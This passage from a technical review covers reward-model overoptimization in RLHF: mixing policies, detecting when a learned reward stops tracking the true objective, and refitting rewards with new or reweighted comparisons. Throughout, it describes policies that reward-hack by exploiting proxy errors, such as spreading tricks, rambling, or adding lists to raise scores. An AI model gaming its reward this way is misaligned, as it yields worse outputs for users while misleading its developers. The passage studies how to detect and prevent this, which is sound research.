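Suppose one policy goes left twice and another goes right twice. If the agent chooses between them with equal probability once, at the start, it ends up at the far left half the time and at the far right half the time. If it chooses again at each step, it ends up in the middle half the time, which never happens under either policy alone. Hazan and colleagues use a small example of this kind to show that entropy can be concave in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities.

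For a language model, the developer can choose one of the two models for each response. Choosing again for each token would mix tokens from both models within a response. With γ = 0.1 and a 300-token response, the chance that every token came from the old model would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

A single policy can have exactly the same occupancy measure as the mixture. Hazan and colleagues recall a standard result that the policy only has to choose each action in each state as often as the mixture does there. For text, this means averaging the two models' next-token probabilities, with each model weighted by its share of the mixture (γ for the new model, 1 − γ for the old one) times its probability of writing the response so far. If γ is 0.1 and the opening of a response is nine times as likely under the new model as under the old one, both models get equal weight for the next token. The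 developer still has to run both models.

The number of models also grows. Pokutta notes that the result after k updates can combine up to k + 1 components, so ten updates could leave a developer with eleven language models to store. The developer could train one network to imitate samples from the mixture, but imitation adds errors.

*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung et al., 2021) uses imitation in a related method for robots with physical limits on their movements. In each state, the method moves the current action part of the way towards the allowed action that is best under the linear approximation, then trains the network to output the result. This mixes actions rather than policies, because each policy chooses a single action in each state. The method outperformed benchmark methods on several control tasks, but its convergence guarantee covers only the version that stores the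 policy as a table, not the neural network version.

Averaging the two networks' weights takes less memory than keeping both, but it only approximates mixing their probabilities. Suppose one parameter θ sets the probability of style A to σ(θ), and step 2 stops when the new policy uses style A 99.9% of the time. Mixing the probabilities with γ = 0.24 gives p = 0.392, but averaging θ gives p = 0.647. If the new policy had reached 99.999%, mixing would still give 0.392, while averaging θ would give 0.847 and leave U below its starting value. Averaging gives such different results because the two new policies have values of θ that are far apart, even though they behave almost identically.

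Mixtures cause less trouble when the policy controls a population, because different members can follow different paths. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (Yu, You and Pei, 2026) applies Frank–Wolfe updates to swarms of drones and groups of satellites. Each round finds the best path for one member, given the crowding caused by the others, and assigns a share of the population to that path. The shortfall shrinks at the usual 1/k rate if the crowding cost makes the problem convex. *Convexifying Mean-Field Control* (Yu, You and Pei, 2026), a shorter paper on the same method, reports solving a three-dimensional problem with ten obstacles in minutes on an ordinary workstation.

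### One model instead of a mixture

Two methods for image and molecule generators use the marginal reward without building a mixture. Flow Density Control, from De Santi and colleagues, recalculates the marginal reward each round and fine-tunes the generator on it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. This is the mirror-descent update from the discussion of moving references. The fine-tuned generator replaces the old one, so only one model needs to be stored.

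The fine-tuning step uses the derivative of the marginal reward with respect to the image or molecule. For lower-tail CVaR, this is the derivative of the ordinary score for outputs below the cutoff and zero for the rest. For entropy, it comes from quantities the generator already computes. Text has no such derivative, because a token can't change by a small amount, so a language-model version would need a different fine-tuning method, such as a policy gradient. De Santi and colleagues prove that the method converges under certain conditions. In their tests, it optimized objectives for images and molecules that ordinary reward fine-tuning cannot express.

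Fenchel Tilting, from Bobrin and colleagues, avoids the repeated fine-tuning. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is the reference policy tilted by exp(g*/β), where g* is the marginal reward at the optimum. In the variety example, with p = 0.2 as the reference and β = 1, the optimum is at p = 0.33, where the slope is about 0.68. A developer who knew this slope could reach the optimum by fine-tuning once with a reward gap of 0.68. Using the initial gap of 1.2 would move p too far, to 0.454.

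g* depends on a policy the developer hasn't found yet. For a concave objective, any candidate reward plus a suitable constant gives an upper bound on U that is linear in the policy. Bobrin and colleagues adjust the candidate to make this bound, minus the penalty, as low as possible. Under suitable conditions, the minimum equals the best achievable value, and the candidate is then g*. Until then, the value can improve by at most the difference between the bound and its current level, much as with the Frank–Wolfe gap. Many useful objectives depend on only a few averages, so the method has only a few numbers to find. For lower-tail CVaR, which is convex, it instead searches for the best cutoff score.

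The whole procedure uses a stored set of samples from the original generator. Each sample gets a weight, and the generator trains once on the weighted set with its usual loss. Bobrin and colleagues report that this was 10 to 20 times faster than earlier fine-tuning methods on image and molecule benchmarks and gave better results on a range of objectives.

Fenchel Tilting was also compared with Flow Density Control on a toy problem in which high-scoring outputs lie on two rings and the objective combines the average of the worst 20% of scores with a KL penalty. Flow Density Control achieved a higher value for that average, but its outputs missed one ring entirely. Fenchel Tilting came closest to the optimal distribution, which was calculated separately.

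The stored samples have an advantage when the score is a learned reward, because the developer needs to score only the original model's outputs, where the reward is most accurate. But if the original model rarely gives a good answer, the stored samples may not include one.

### What this means for language models

None of these papers tested a Frank–Wolfe update on a language model. Their experiments cover simulated control, swarms, images and molecules. Matrenok and colleagues apply marginal rewards to language models in their work on pass@k, but they use a KL penalty instead of a mixture. The missing experiment is a comparison, at equal compute, between mixing in a newly trained language model and taking a KL-limited step on the same marginal reward.

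A Frank–Wolfe update would probably cause problems in standard RLHF. If the true objective is the average of a fixed score, C is zero and the cautious rule gives γ = 1. The update then replaces the model with s, which maximizes the learned reward without any limit, and experiments on overoptimization show that this can go badly. If a developer chose a smaller γ, the overoptimized model s would still write a fraction γ of the responses.

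A smaller γ also reduces the predicted gain and the fit error by the same proportion. In the earlier best-of-n example, choosing the best of 64 answers did not guarantee a gain, because the largest possible loss from fit error exceeded the rise in the learned score. Using best-of-64 for only a tenth of the responses divides both by ten, so there is still no guarantee, but choosing the best of eight does guarantee a gain. Optimizing s less strongly for the reward can therefore guarantee a gain when reducing γ cannot.

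Mixing limits the damage from a single large error. In the earlier example of a trick that the reference policy uses once in 10,000 responses, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 let the trick's share rise to 69% when the reward overrated it by 1 point. A Frank–Wolfe update with γ = 0.1 raises the share to 10%, however large the error is. But the share also rises to 10% when the reward overrates the trick by only 0.01 points, an error that would hardly matter under the KL penalty. The mixing step uses the reward only to decide which response is best, so a tiny error can have the same effect as a huge one.

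## How can one tell that the reward has stopped tracking the objective?

The most reliable way is to have a trusted source, such as an expert, score some of the current policy's outputs, then compare the real gain with the gain the learned reward predicted. Trusted scores are expensive, so developers also use signals that need few or no new labels. These can give an early warning, but each misses some kinds of error.

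### Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain

Numerical optimization has a standard test for whether a local approximation still holds. After each step, the algorithm computes

ratio = actual gain / predicted gain.

UW-Madison's *Lecture 24 trust region* (2025) explains that a large positive ratio means the approximation and the objective agree well within the permitted step. A common rule shrinks the permitted step when the ratio is below 1/4 and enlarges it when the ratio is above 3/4.

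In the variety example, where U = 2p(1 − p), suppose the developer keeps the reward fitted at p = 0.2 while the policy moves.

| p | U | Ratio since p = 0.2 | Ratio since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.734 | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.89 |

U peaks at p = 0.5, where the ratio since the start is still 0.5. Whenever the slope falls at a constant rate, the average slope on the way to the peak is half the initial slope. A developer who waited for that ratio to become negative would therefore stop far too late. The ratio since the previous checkpoint becomes negative as soon as U falls below its value at that checkpoint.

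Learned rewards are usually in log-odds, so the developer has to convert the predicted gain to the units of the trusted score. They can do this by fitting a line that predicts trusted scores from learned scores on the starting policy's outputs, then multiplying the predicted gain by the line's slope. The ratio of the trusted-score gain to the converted prediction then starts near 1, and a later fall shows that the error is growing as the policy moves away from its starting point.

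If the line slopes downwards, the learned reward already points the wrong way at the start. This is fit error, so the developer has to change the reward rather than shorten the step.

### Reward hacking as a property of one update

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) defines an update from π to π' as inducing reward hacking if it raises the expected training reward but lowers the expected intended reward. For such an update, the predicted gain is positive and the ratio is negative.

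In the variety example, the move from p = 0.5 to p = 0.734 is reward hacking under the update-level definition. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares the true reward with its starting level, so no move qualifies as reward hacking until p passes 0.8. The update-level definition therefore gives an earlier warning.

However, whether a change counts as reward hacking depends on what counts as one update. A single jump from p = 0.2 to p = 0.734 raises U from 0.32 to 0.39, so it isn't reward hacking. The second part of the same move, treated as its own update, is reward hacking because it lowers U. A developer who checks U rarely can therefore miss a decline that follows a larger gain.

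### How many labels a check needs

Suppose the developer collects n independent trusted scores at each of two checkpoints, and the scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ · √(2/n).

A developer who treats a drop of two standard errors as real needs 200 labels per checkpoint to detect a drop of 0.2σ. With 100 labels per checkpoint, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.28σ.

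Even with 200 labels, a check catches a true drop of 0.2σ only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too small as too large. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 400 labels. If the true reward isn't changing, each check also has a 2.3% chance of falsely showing a drop of at least two standard errors, so ten independent checks have about a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm.

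Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the number of labels needed, by half if differences between prompts account for half the variance in scores.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had a limited budget of expert labels. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with stronger Claude models standing in for the human expert. When they built the reward by prompting a model, they collected 100 expert scores every 50 training steps to check for a decline. These checks and the choice between candidate rewards used most of their label budget.

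Their story expert's scores for the same story varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. With 100 labels per checkpoint and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, this noise alone makes drops smaller than about 1.3 points undetectable, and differences between stories raise that threshold. A developer also can't skip the checks by reusing the stopping point from an earlier run, because Ye and Benton found that the decline could begin at quite different points in runs that differed only in their random seed.

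Noise is especially troublesome for small steps. *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions* (2022) points out that the predicted gain shrinks with the step but the noise in the measured gain doesn't. If a step has a true and predicted gain of 0.02, and the measurement can be off by 0.1, the ratio of measured to predicted gain can be anything from −4 to 6. To correct for this, the paper adds an allowance for noise to both the numerator and the denominator. With an allowance of 0.2, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 1.45.

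When the data can't show whether a step helped, the allowance brings the ratio close to 1, so the algorithm accepts the step. Even if the step had lost 0.02 and the measurement were exact, the ratio would be (−0.02 + 0.2) / (0.02 + 0.2) = 0.82, which would look acceptable. A long series of small losses could pass this way. The developer should also compare each checkpoint with the policy at the last refit, because the accumulated loss is easier to detect.

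### Estimating the gain from advantages

The ratio shows what has already happened. Ye and Benton also tried to estimate in advance how much an update would raise the expert's score. They assume that an update changes the probability of each response in proportion to its proxy advantage, which is its advantage under the learned reward:

Δπ(y) ≈ η · π(y) · A_proxy(y),

where η is the size of the update. Multiplying each change by the expert's score R_expert(y) and adding them up gives

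expected expert gain ≈ η · Σ_y π(y) · A_proxy(y) · R_expert(y).

Proxy advantages average to zero, so subtracting the average expert score from R_expert doesn't change the expected gain. The gain is therefore η times the average product of the proxy and expert advantages, which is the earlier formula for a small tilt, η · Cov(r, g).

In the variety example at p = 0.2, suppose the learned reward has a gap of 1.0 between the styles instead of the correct 1.2. Style A has a proxy advantage of 0.8 and a true advantage of 0.96, while style B has −0.2 and −0.24. The average product of the proxy and true advantages is 0.192, and multiplying it by the tilt η gives the estimated gain. For η = 0.1, the estimated and real gains are both 0.0192. For η = 2, the estimate is 0.384 but the real gain is 0.136.

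Dividing the average product of the two kinds of advantage by both their standard deviations gives their correlation. Ye and Benton calculated this correlation for each prompt, averaged it over prompts, and found that a clean measurement takes on the order of a thousand samples. The standard error of a correlation ρ from n independent samples is about (1 − ρ²)/√n. At ρ = 0.4, this is 0.08 with 100 samples and 0.03 with 1,000. Ye and Benton's candidate grading prompts differed in correlation by about 0.1 either way, so 100 samples would barely distinguish them.

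Correlation fell during training, and it tended to fall faster for rewards that were easier to overoptimize. Among rewards made by similar procedures, those with a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies. This did not hold across procedures. Prompts containing example grades could have a high correlation, but policies overoptimized against them sooner than against written rubrics.

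A positive correlation didn't guarantee improvement either, since in later rounds of the story-writing runs it was sometimes positive while the expert reward was falling. When Ye and Benton added up the estimated gains over a run, the estimates were overwhelmingly positive even during declines. They also tried a version of the estimate that multiplies the gradient of the expert reward by the actual change in the model's parameters. Around step 560 of one run, it predicted a decrease, but a much smaller one than the expert scores showed.

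Curvature in the objective can't explain these errors, because the expert scored each story separately. Ye and Benton suggest that rewards fall more abruptly than they rise. Incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can suddenly spread through the outputs and make the reward collapse. For example, if an update makes 5% of stories ramble until they hit the length limit, and each scores 0 instead of 60, the average falls by 3 points. If hardly any earlier samples rambled, rambling stories contribute almost nothing to the average product, so the estimate misses the loss. The explanation is plausible, but Ye and Benton didn't test it separately, and they ran only one or two seeds per method.

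For a developer, a negative correlation is a good reason to stop, but a positive one isn't enough reason to continue.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is a weak guide

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. If the test set is fixed, this number stays the same as the policy moves, even when the reward has become useless for the policy's current outputs. Accuracy also does not measure how far apart the two scores in a pair are.

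*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learned reward has variance V over the starting policy's responses, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). Policy gradient training can therefore be extremely slow even with a reward that ranks every pair correctly, if that reward gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

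They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the standard UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which keeps every ranking but has smaller gaps between scores. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the true reward, all put on a common scale.

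| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The first and third rewards switch ranks depending on whose responses the test uses. Razin and colleagues found that rewards with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's responses were poor for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

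After one pass through the training prompts on UltraFeedback, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The negative correlation partly reflects the compressed reward, which was designed to be accurate and slow. Combining variance with accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

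Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate rewards also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. High reward variance makes a policy move quickly, but not necessarily in the right direction. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best true reward. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

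### Errors that harm and errors that help

Some wrong scores have little effect on training, and some even speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simple policy with one prompt, in which each response has its own logit. Training changes each logit at the rate

π(y) · A_proxy(y).

A wrong score that stays below the policy's average usually does no harm, because the response loses probability anyway. The exception is when the response is actually the best one. A wrong score for a very rare response also has little effect at first, because its logit changes slowly.

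This result is consistent with the earlier example of a rare trick that became common under a KL penalty, because that example concerned the best policy under the penalty, while this result covers a limited amount of training. The longer training lasts, the rarer a response must be for its error to remain negligible.

An error in the reward can help if it keeps the policy away from mediocre responses. Suppose the best response scores 1 and has probability 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has probability 20%, and the rest score −1. The average score is −0.62. The best response's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response's logit grows.

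The same mechanism can make an error harmful without causing a decline. If the reward gives a bad but common response a middling score, the policy may get stuck on it, even though the best response still scores highest.

Partial credit can cause the reward to stop tracking the objective. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, a model given half the reward for each sometimes learned only the easier one, while a model rewarded only for satisfying both learned both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

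An adjusted version of accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if every worse response scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so even a measure that accounts for the starting policy can't replace trusted scores of the trained policy's outputs.

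### Disagreement among reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree on responses like those in the training data but can differ on others. Rising disagreement may therefore show that the policy has left the region the labels cover. Measuring it takes more computation but no new labels.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, lowered the reward when reward models disagreed. They trained five models with different random seeds and tried two cautious ways to combine their scores: taking the lowest score, or taking the average minus λ times the variance. If the five models score one response 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.1, and another 4, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4, both responses average 2. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty reduces the first response's score to 1.99 and the second's to 0.65.

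A gold reward model labeled the comparisons, and 25% of the labels were reversed to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious reward led to overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but the plain average did. With PPO, the cautious rewards reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

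Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. As RLHF continued, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models that shared their pretraining, as all five of Coste and colleagues' models did, agreed more, so disagreement among them was a weaker warning.

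Reward models shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, while only about 8% of those in the comparison data did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so checking for disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

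Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly states the necessary assumption that the average reward error is no larger than some increasing function of the disagreement. The lists and long summaries violate this assumption because their error was large and the disagreement was small.

A developer can catch some shared errors by tracking simple properties of the outputs, such as their length or the share that contain lists, and comparing them with the labelled data. This works only for properties the developer thinks to measure. An independent judge can also help. A language model that had not seen the comparisons used to train the rewards revealed more reward hacking than a large evaluator trained on them.

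### Rules that need no new labels

Opryshko and colleagues turn their definition into a test for agents. When an unexpected reward arrives, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both with its current estimate of the expected return, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

If the estimate is within ε of the true return for both copies, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy at most 2ε worse than leaving it out, because one score can be ε too high and the other ε too low. This bound applies to each accepted experience separately, so small losses can add up. The method also needs initial data without reward hacking, so that the estimate starts reasonably accurate. In four grid-based games and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as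 training on the true reward. These tests didn't include language models.

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues also needs no new labels during training. It assumes that the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most θ. The rule divides the rise in the learned reward by the distance moved in occupancy measure, and stops training when this rate falls below sin θ times its maximum. That threshold is half the maximum at θ = 30° but 87% at θ = 60°, so a developer who trusts the learned reward less, and therefore sets a larger θ, stops much sooner.

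The rule is safe if the developer overestimates θ, although it then gives up more reward. If the developer underestimates θ, the final policy can be as bad as one trained without the rule. The developer can estimate θ from a limited number of trusted evaluations, so the method still needs some labels. Occupancy measures also take a lot of computation in large environments.

The theory assumes the true objective is the average of a fixed reward. In the variety example, the learned reward rises at the same rate per unit of distance from p = 0.2 to p = 1, so the rule never stops training, even though U falls to zero. The gradient norm, another label-free signal, doesn't help here either, because it shrinks as the policy loses variety.

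Karwowski and colleagues also suggest that when the rule applies, the developer could collect more information about the true reward and improve the learned one, which would be less wasteful than ending training.

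## When should the reward be refitted, and on which data?

A developer should refit the reward before the policy's true performance has fallen far, using both the old comparisons and new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Small-scale experiments support this, but they differ on whether to then keep training the current policy or restart from the original model.

### The loop

Each round has four steps:

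1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Ask judges to compare or score them.
3. Refit the reward to the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
4. Train the policy on the new reward until the next refit.

Fresh samples help because they contain the behaviour that the last reward encouraged. In the earlier example, the original model used a trick once in 10,000 responses, so 1,000 comparisons of its responses would probably contain no instance of it. If training raises the trick's share to 10%, about 180 of 1,000 new comparisons pair a response that uses the trick with one that doesn't, and the judges' choices can correct the reward. If the share reaches 99.9%, only about two comparisons do. In nearly all the others, both responses use the trick, so the judges' choices can't show whether it is good. A developer who has waited that long can still get useful labels by pairing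 the policy's responses with those of an earlier model.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers collected new human comparisons about once a week and retrained on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) says the aim was to correct poor calibration on high-scoring responses, where data was scarce. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team also gathered comparisons from its recent models before further training. Llama 3 later went through several rounds of rejection sampling (keeping only the best-scoring responses), supervised fine-tuning and DPO, according to Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama. The controlled comparisons between versions of this retraining loop come from smaller simulations.

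### Pooling old and new comparisons

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. Every round, they restarted the policy from the original model and trained a new reward model on the newest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a mixture from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data.

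All three choices did much better than a single round. The first-round policy's gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, while the later policies' scores stayed positive. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size mixture did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

Round four had no more new comparisons than round one, so fresh data helped even without extra labels. The pooled set was four times as large by then, and the fixed-size mixture had only a small advantage, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the number of labels. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original model, so it isn't clear how much of the pooled result required several rounds.

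The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of learned and gold reward scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough.

Combining the reward models from different rounds was less effective than pooling their data. Averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights did not clearly improve on the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the pooled result by round four, but both methods require running every past reward model on each response.

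Pooling old and new comparisons can do harm if the reward model is too simple. The earlier example used a reward model that can only multiply a summary's length by a constant. Fitting it to short summaries gave a constant of 3, and fitting it to long ones gave −3. An equal mixture gives zero, so the reward is the same for every length. Fitting only the newest comparisons would at least move the policy in the right direction. A large network is less likely to have this problem because it can fit both regions.

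### Getting more from each label

In experiments on short stories and research plans, Ye and Benton compared the original policy with one trained directly on the simulated expert's scores, and measured how much of the performance gap between them each kind of reward closed. Direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 expert-graded samples.

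| Reward | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: label saving | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: label saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader, never refitted | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Grader with refitted prompts | up to 35% | 50-fold | about 35% | 30-fold |
| Fine-tuned grader, fewer labels | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuned grader, most labels | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | – |

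To refit a prompt, a strong model read ten responses graded by both the expert and the proxy, then wrote a rubric meant to bring the proxy's grades closer to the expert's. It wrote 10 or 20 rubrics at a time, and the grades from the three that agreed best with the expert were averaged. Rewriting the rubric more than once added little. On the research plans, the original grader did as well as the rewritten one. Putting the expert's graded examples in the prompt was also mostly ineffective, although separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap.

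Fine-tuning teaches the grader to reproduce both the expert's critique and the score. For stories, the smallest version started with 3,000 graded samples from the original model and added 1,500 from the current policy every 500 training steps. The largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. The exact interval made little difference within a reasonable range. The first batch has to be large, because fine-tuning on a few samples lowered the grader's agreement with the expert before raising it.

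Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative responses for labelling in their prompting experiments. Responses on which the proxy's grades varied most, or differed most from the expert's, were no more useful than random ones.

Written feedback mattered more than the choice of responses. The policy overoptimized a reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores within 200 steps of every refit, even though that model had as much training data as the largest fine-tuned version. Each refit restored the model's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon fell again.

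A likely reason is that a score doesn't show which features of a story earned it. A model can predict scores from any feature that tends to accompany good stories, such as elaborate vocabulary, but the prediction fails once training exaggerates that feature. A critique that cites an incoherent ending rules out many other explanations for the score. Supporting this, graders trained on the expert's written feedback without its scores did as well as graders trained on both. But some of the advantage of training on feedback may come from extra reasoning, because those graders wrote a critique before giving a score, while the scores-only model gave a number immediately.

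### Continue, restart or interpolate?

After a refit, the developer has to choose where the next round of policy training starts. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the original model, continuing from the latest policy, and interpolating between the weights of two networks:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous final policy.

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing. A smaller η undoes part of the last round.

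Restarting was the most robust. Policies that continued after overoptimization didn't recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Interpolation improved steadily on average and did better with a larger reward model, but it couldn't repair the most overoptimized runs and didn't match restarting.

Ye and Benton normally continued from the latest checkpoint, and their fine-tuned graders still recovered the full gap. They also restarted the story-writing policy with the reward from each round. The rewards from rounds two and three recovered the full gap from scratch, but the round-one reward, which was fitted only to the original model's stories, didn't. Near the original model, all these rewards agreed with the expert about equally well, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed better.

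If the policy is restarted from the original model after the reward is refitted, it passes through the whole range from that model to the final policy. The reward has to be accurate across that range, which is another reason to keep the old comparisons. A policy that continues training from its current position needs an accurate reward mainly near that position.

The two studies probably disagree because their policies had degraded by different amounts before the refit. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each round without stopping when the gold score fell. By the time they refitted the reward, the policy had lost much of its randomness, so it rarely produced better responses for the new reward to reinforce. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders were more robust, so their policies had degraded less. In their prompting experiments, Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to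 reverse, which is why they checked for it so often. This explanation is tentative because the models also differed greatly in size.

Continuing makes sense while trusted scores are still rising, because it keeps the training already done. If the scores have fallen substantially, restarting is safer. Returning to the last checkpoint before the fall might combine the advantages of both, but neither study compared it with the other options.

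### Importance weighting

When new labels are unavailable, a developer can reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama multiply the loss on each comparison by

w = [π'(chosen) · π'(rejected)] / [π(chosen) · π(rejected)],

where π is the policy that produced the comparisons and π' is the current one. The probability that a judge prefers one of two given responses is the same under both policies, so it cancels. The average weighted loss on the old comparisons then equals the average loss on comparisons from the current policy.

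Suppose a policy gives response A 20% of the time and response B otherwise, and later gives A 50% of the time. A comparison between two As has a weight of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, one between A and B has a weight of 2.5 × 0.625 = 1.56, and one between two Bs has a weight of 0.39. Under the old policy, these weights average 1.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted reward's loss on the current policy exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

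W · [4R + C · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / N)].

Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, N is the number of comparisons, and R measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so if W grows tenfold, keeping the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as much data.

Large weights quickly reduce the effective number of comparisons, which is N divided by the average squared weight. For pairs of independent responses, the average squared weight is (1 + χ²)². For a policy equivalent to best-of-8 sampling, 100,000 old comparisons count as about 5,500. For best-of-64, which is only about 3 nats from the starting policy, they count as about 96. Weighting also can't supply information about responses that never appeared in the data.

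Trained policies often move much farther than 3 nats. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They refitted the reward twice during training and moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy each time. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the policy's response above a reference response.

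| Task and model | Standard training | Two weighted refits |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 billion | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The weights probably explain little of this improvement, because the flattened weights are almost equal. In a single-seed test, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the KL reference without refitting the reward raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. A reward model retrained with equal weights was not tested, so even the last 4.2 points might come from retraining rather than weighting. Unflattened weights did work in a two-dimensional toy problem, where the method came close to the best policy in three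 rounds while standard training stalled.

Refitting added little computation. In one run, each refit took 52 minutes, while the policy training between refits took 169 minutes. But refitting more often gave worse results, perhaps because the network that predicts average rewards had to be retrained from scratch each time and was inaccurate at first.

### Other ways to reuse old labels

A developer could also generate artificial labels for the current policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested a method that samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. The method did worse than standard training in three of four tests. Agreement among a policy's responses is a poor guide to quality if the policy has learned to repeat a mistake.

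Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labelled data from one domain while adjusting its internal representations so that a second network can't tell whether they come from that data or from unlabelled data in another domain. When transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, the method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. With only ten labelled examples from a safety dataset and a large unlabelled set, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

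These accuracies were measured on fixed datasets, so they are weak evidence of how a reward will perform under optimization. The method could also backfire in RLHF. If the current policy has learned a trick, making its responses look like the original model's could remove the features a reward model needs to detect the trick.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Refitting can leave part of the reward in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps a hand-written reward and adds a learned correction. In each round, judges compare the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method fits the correction to all comparisons so far.

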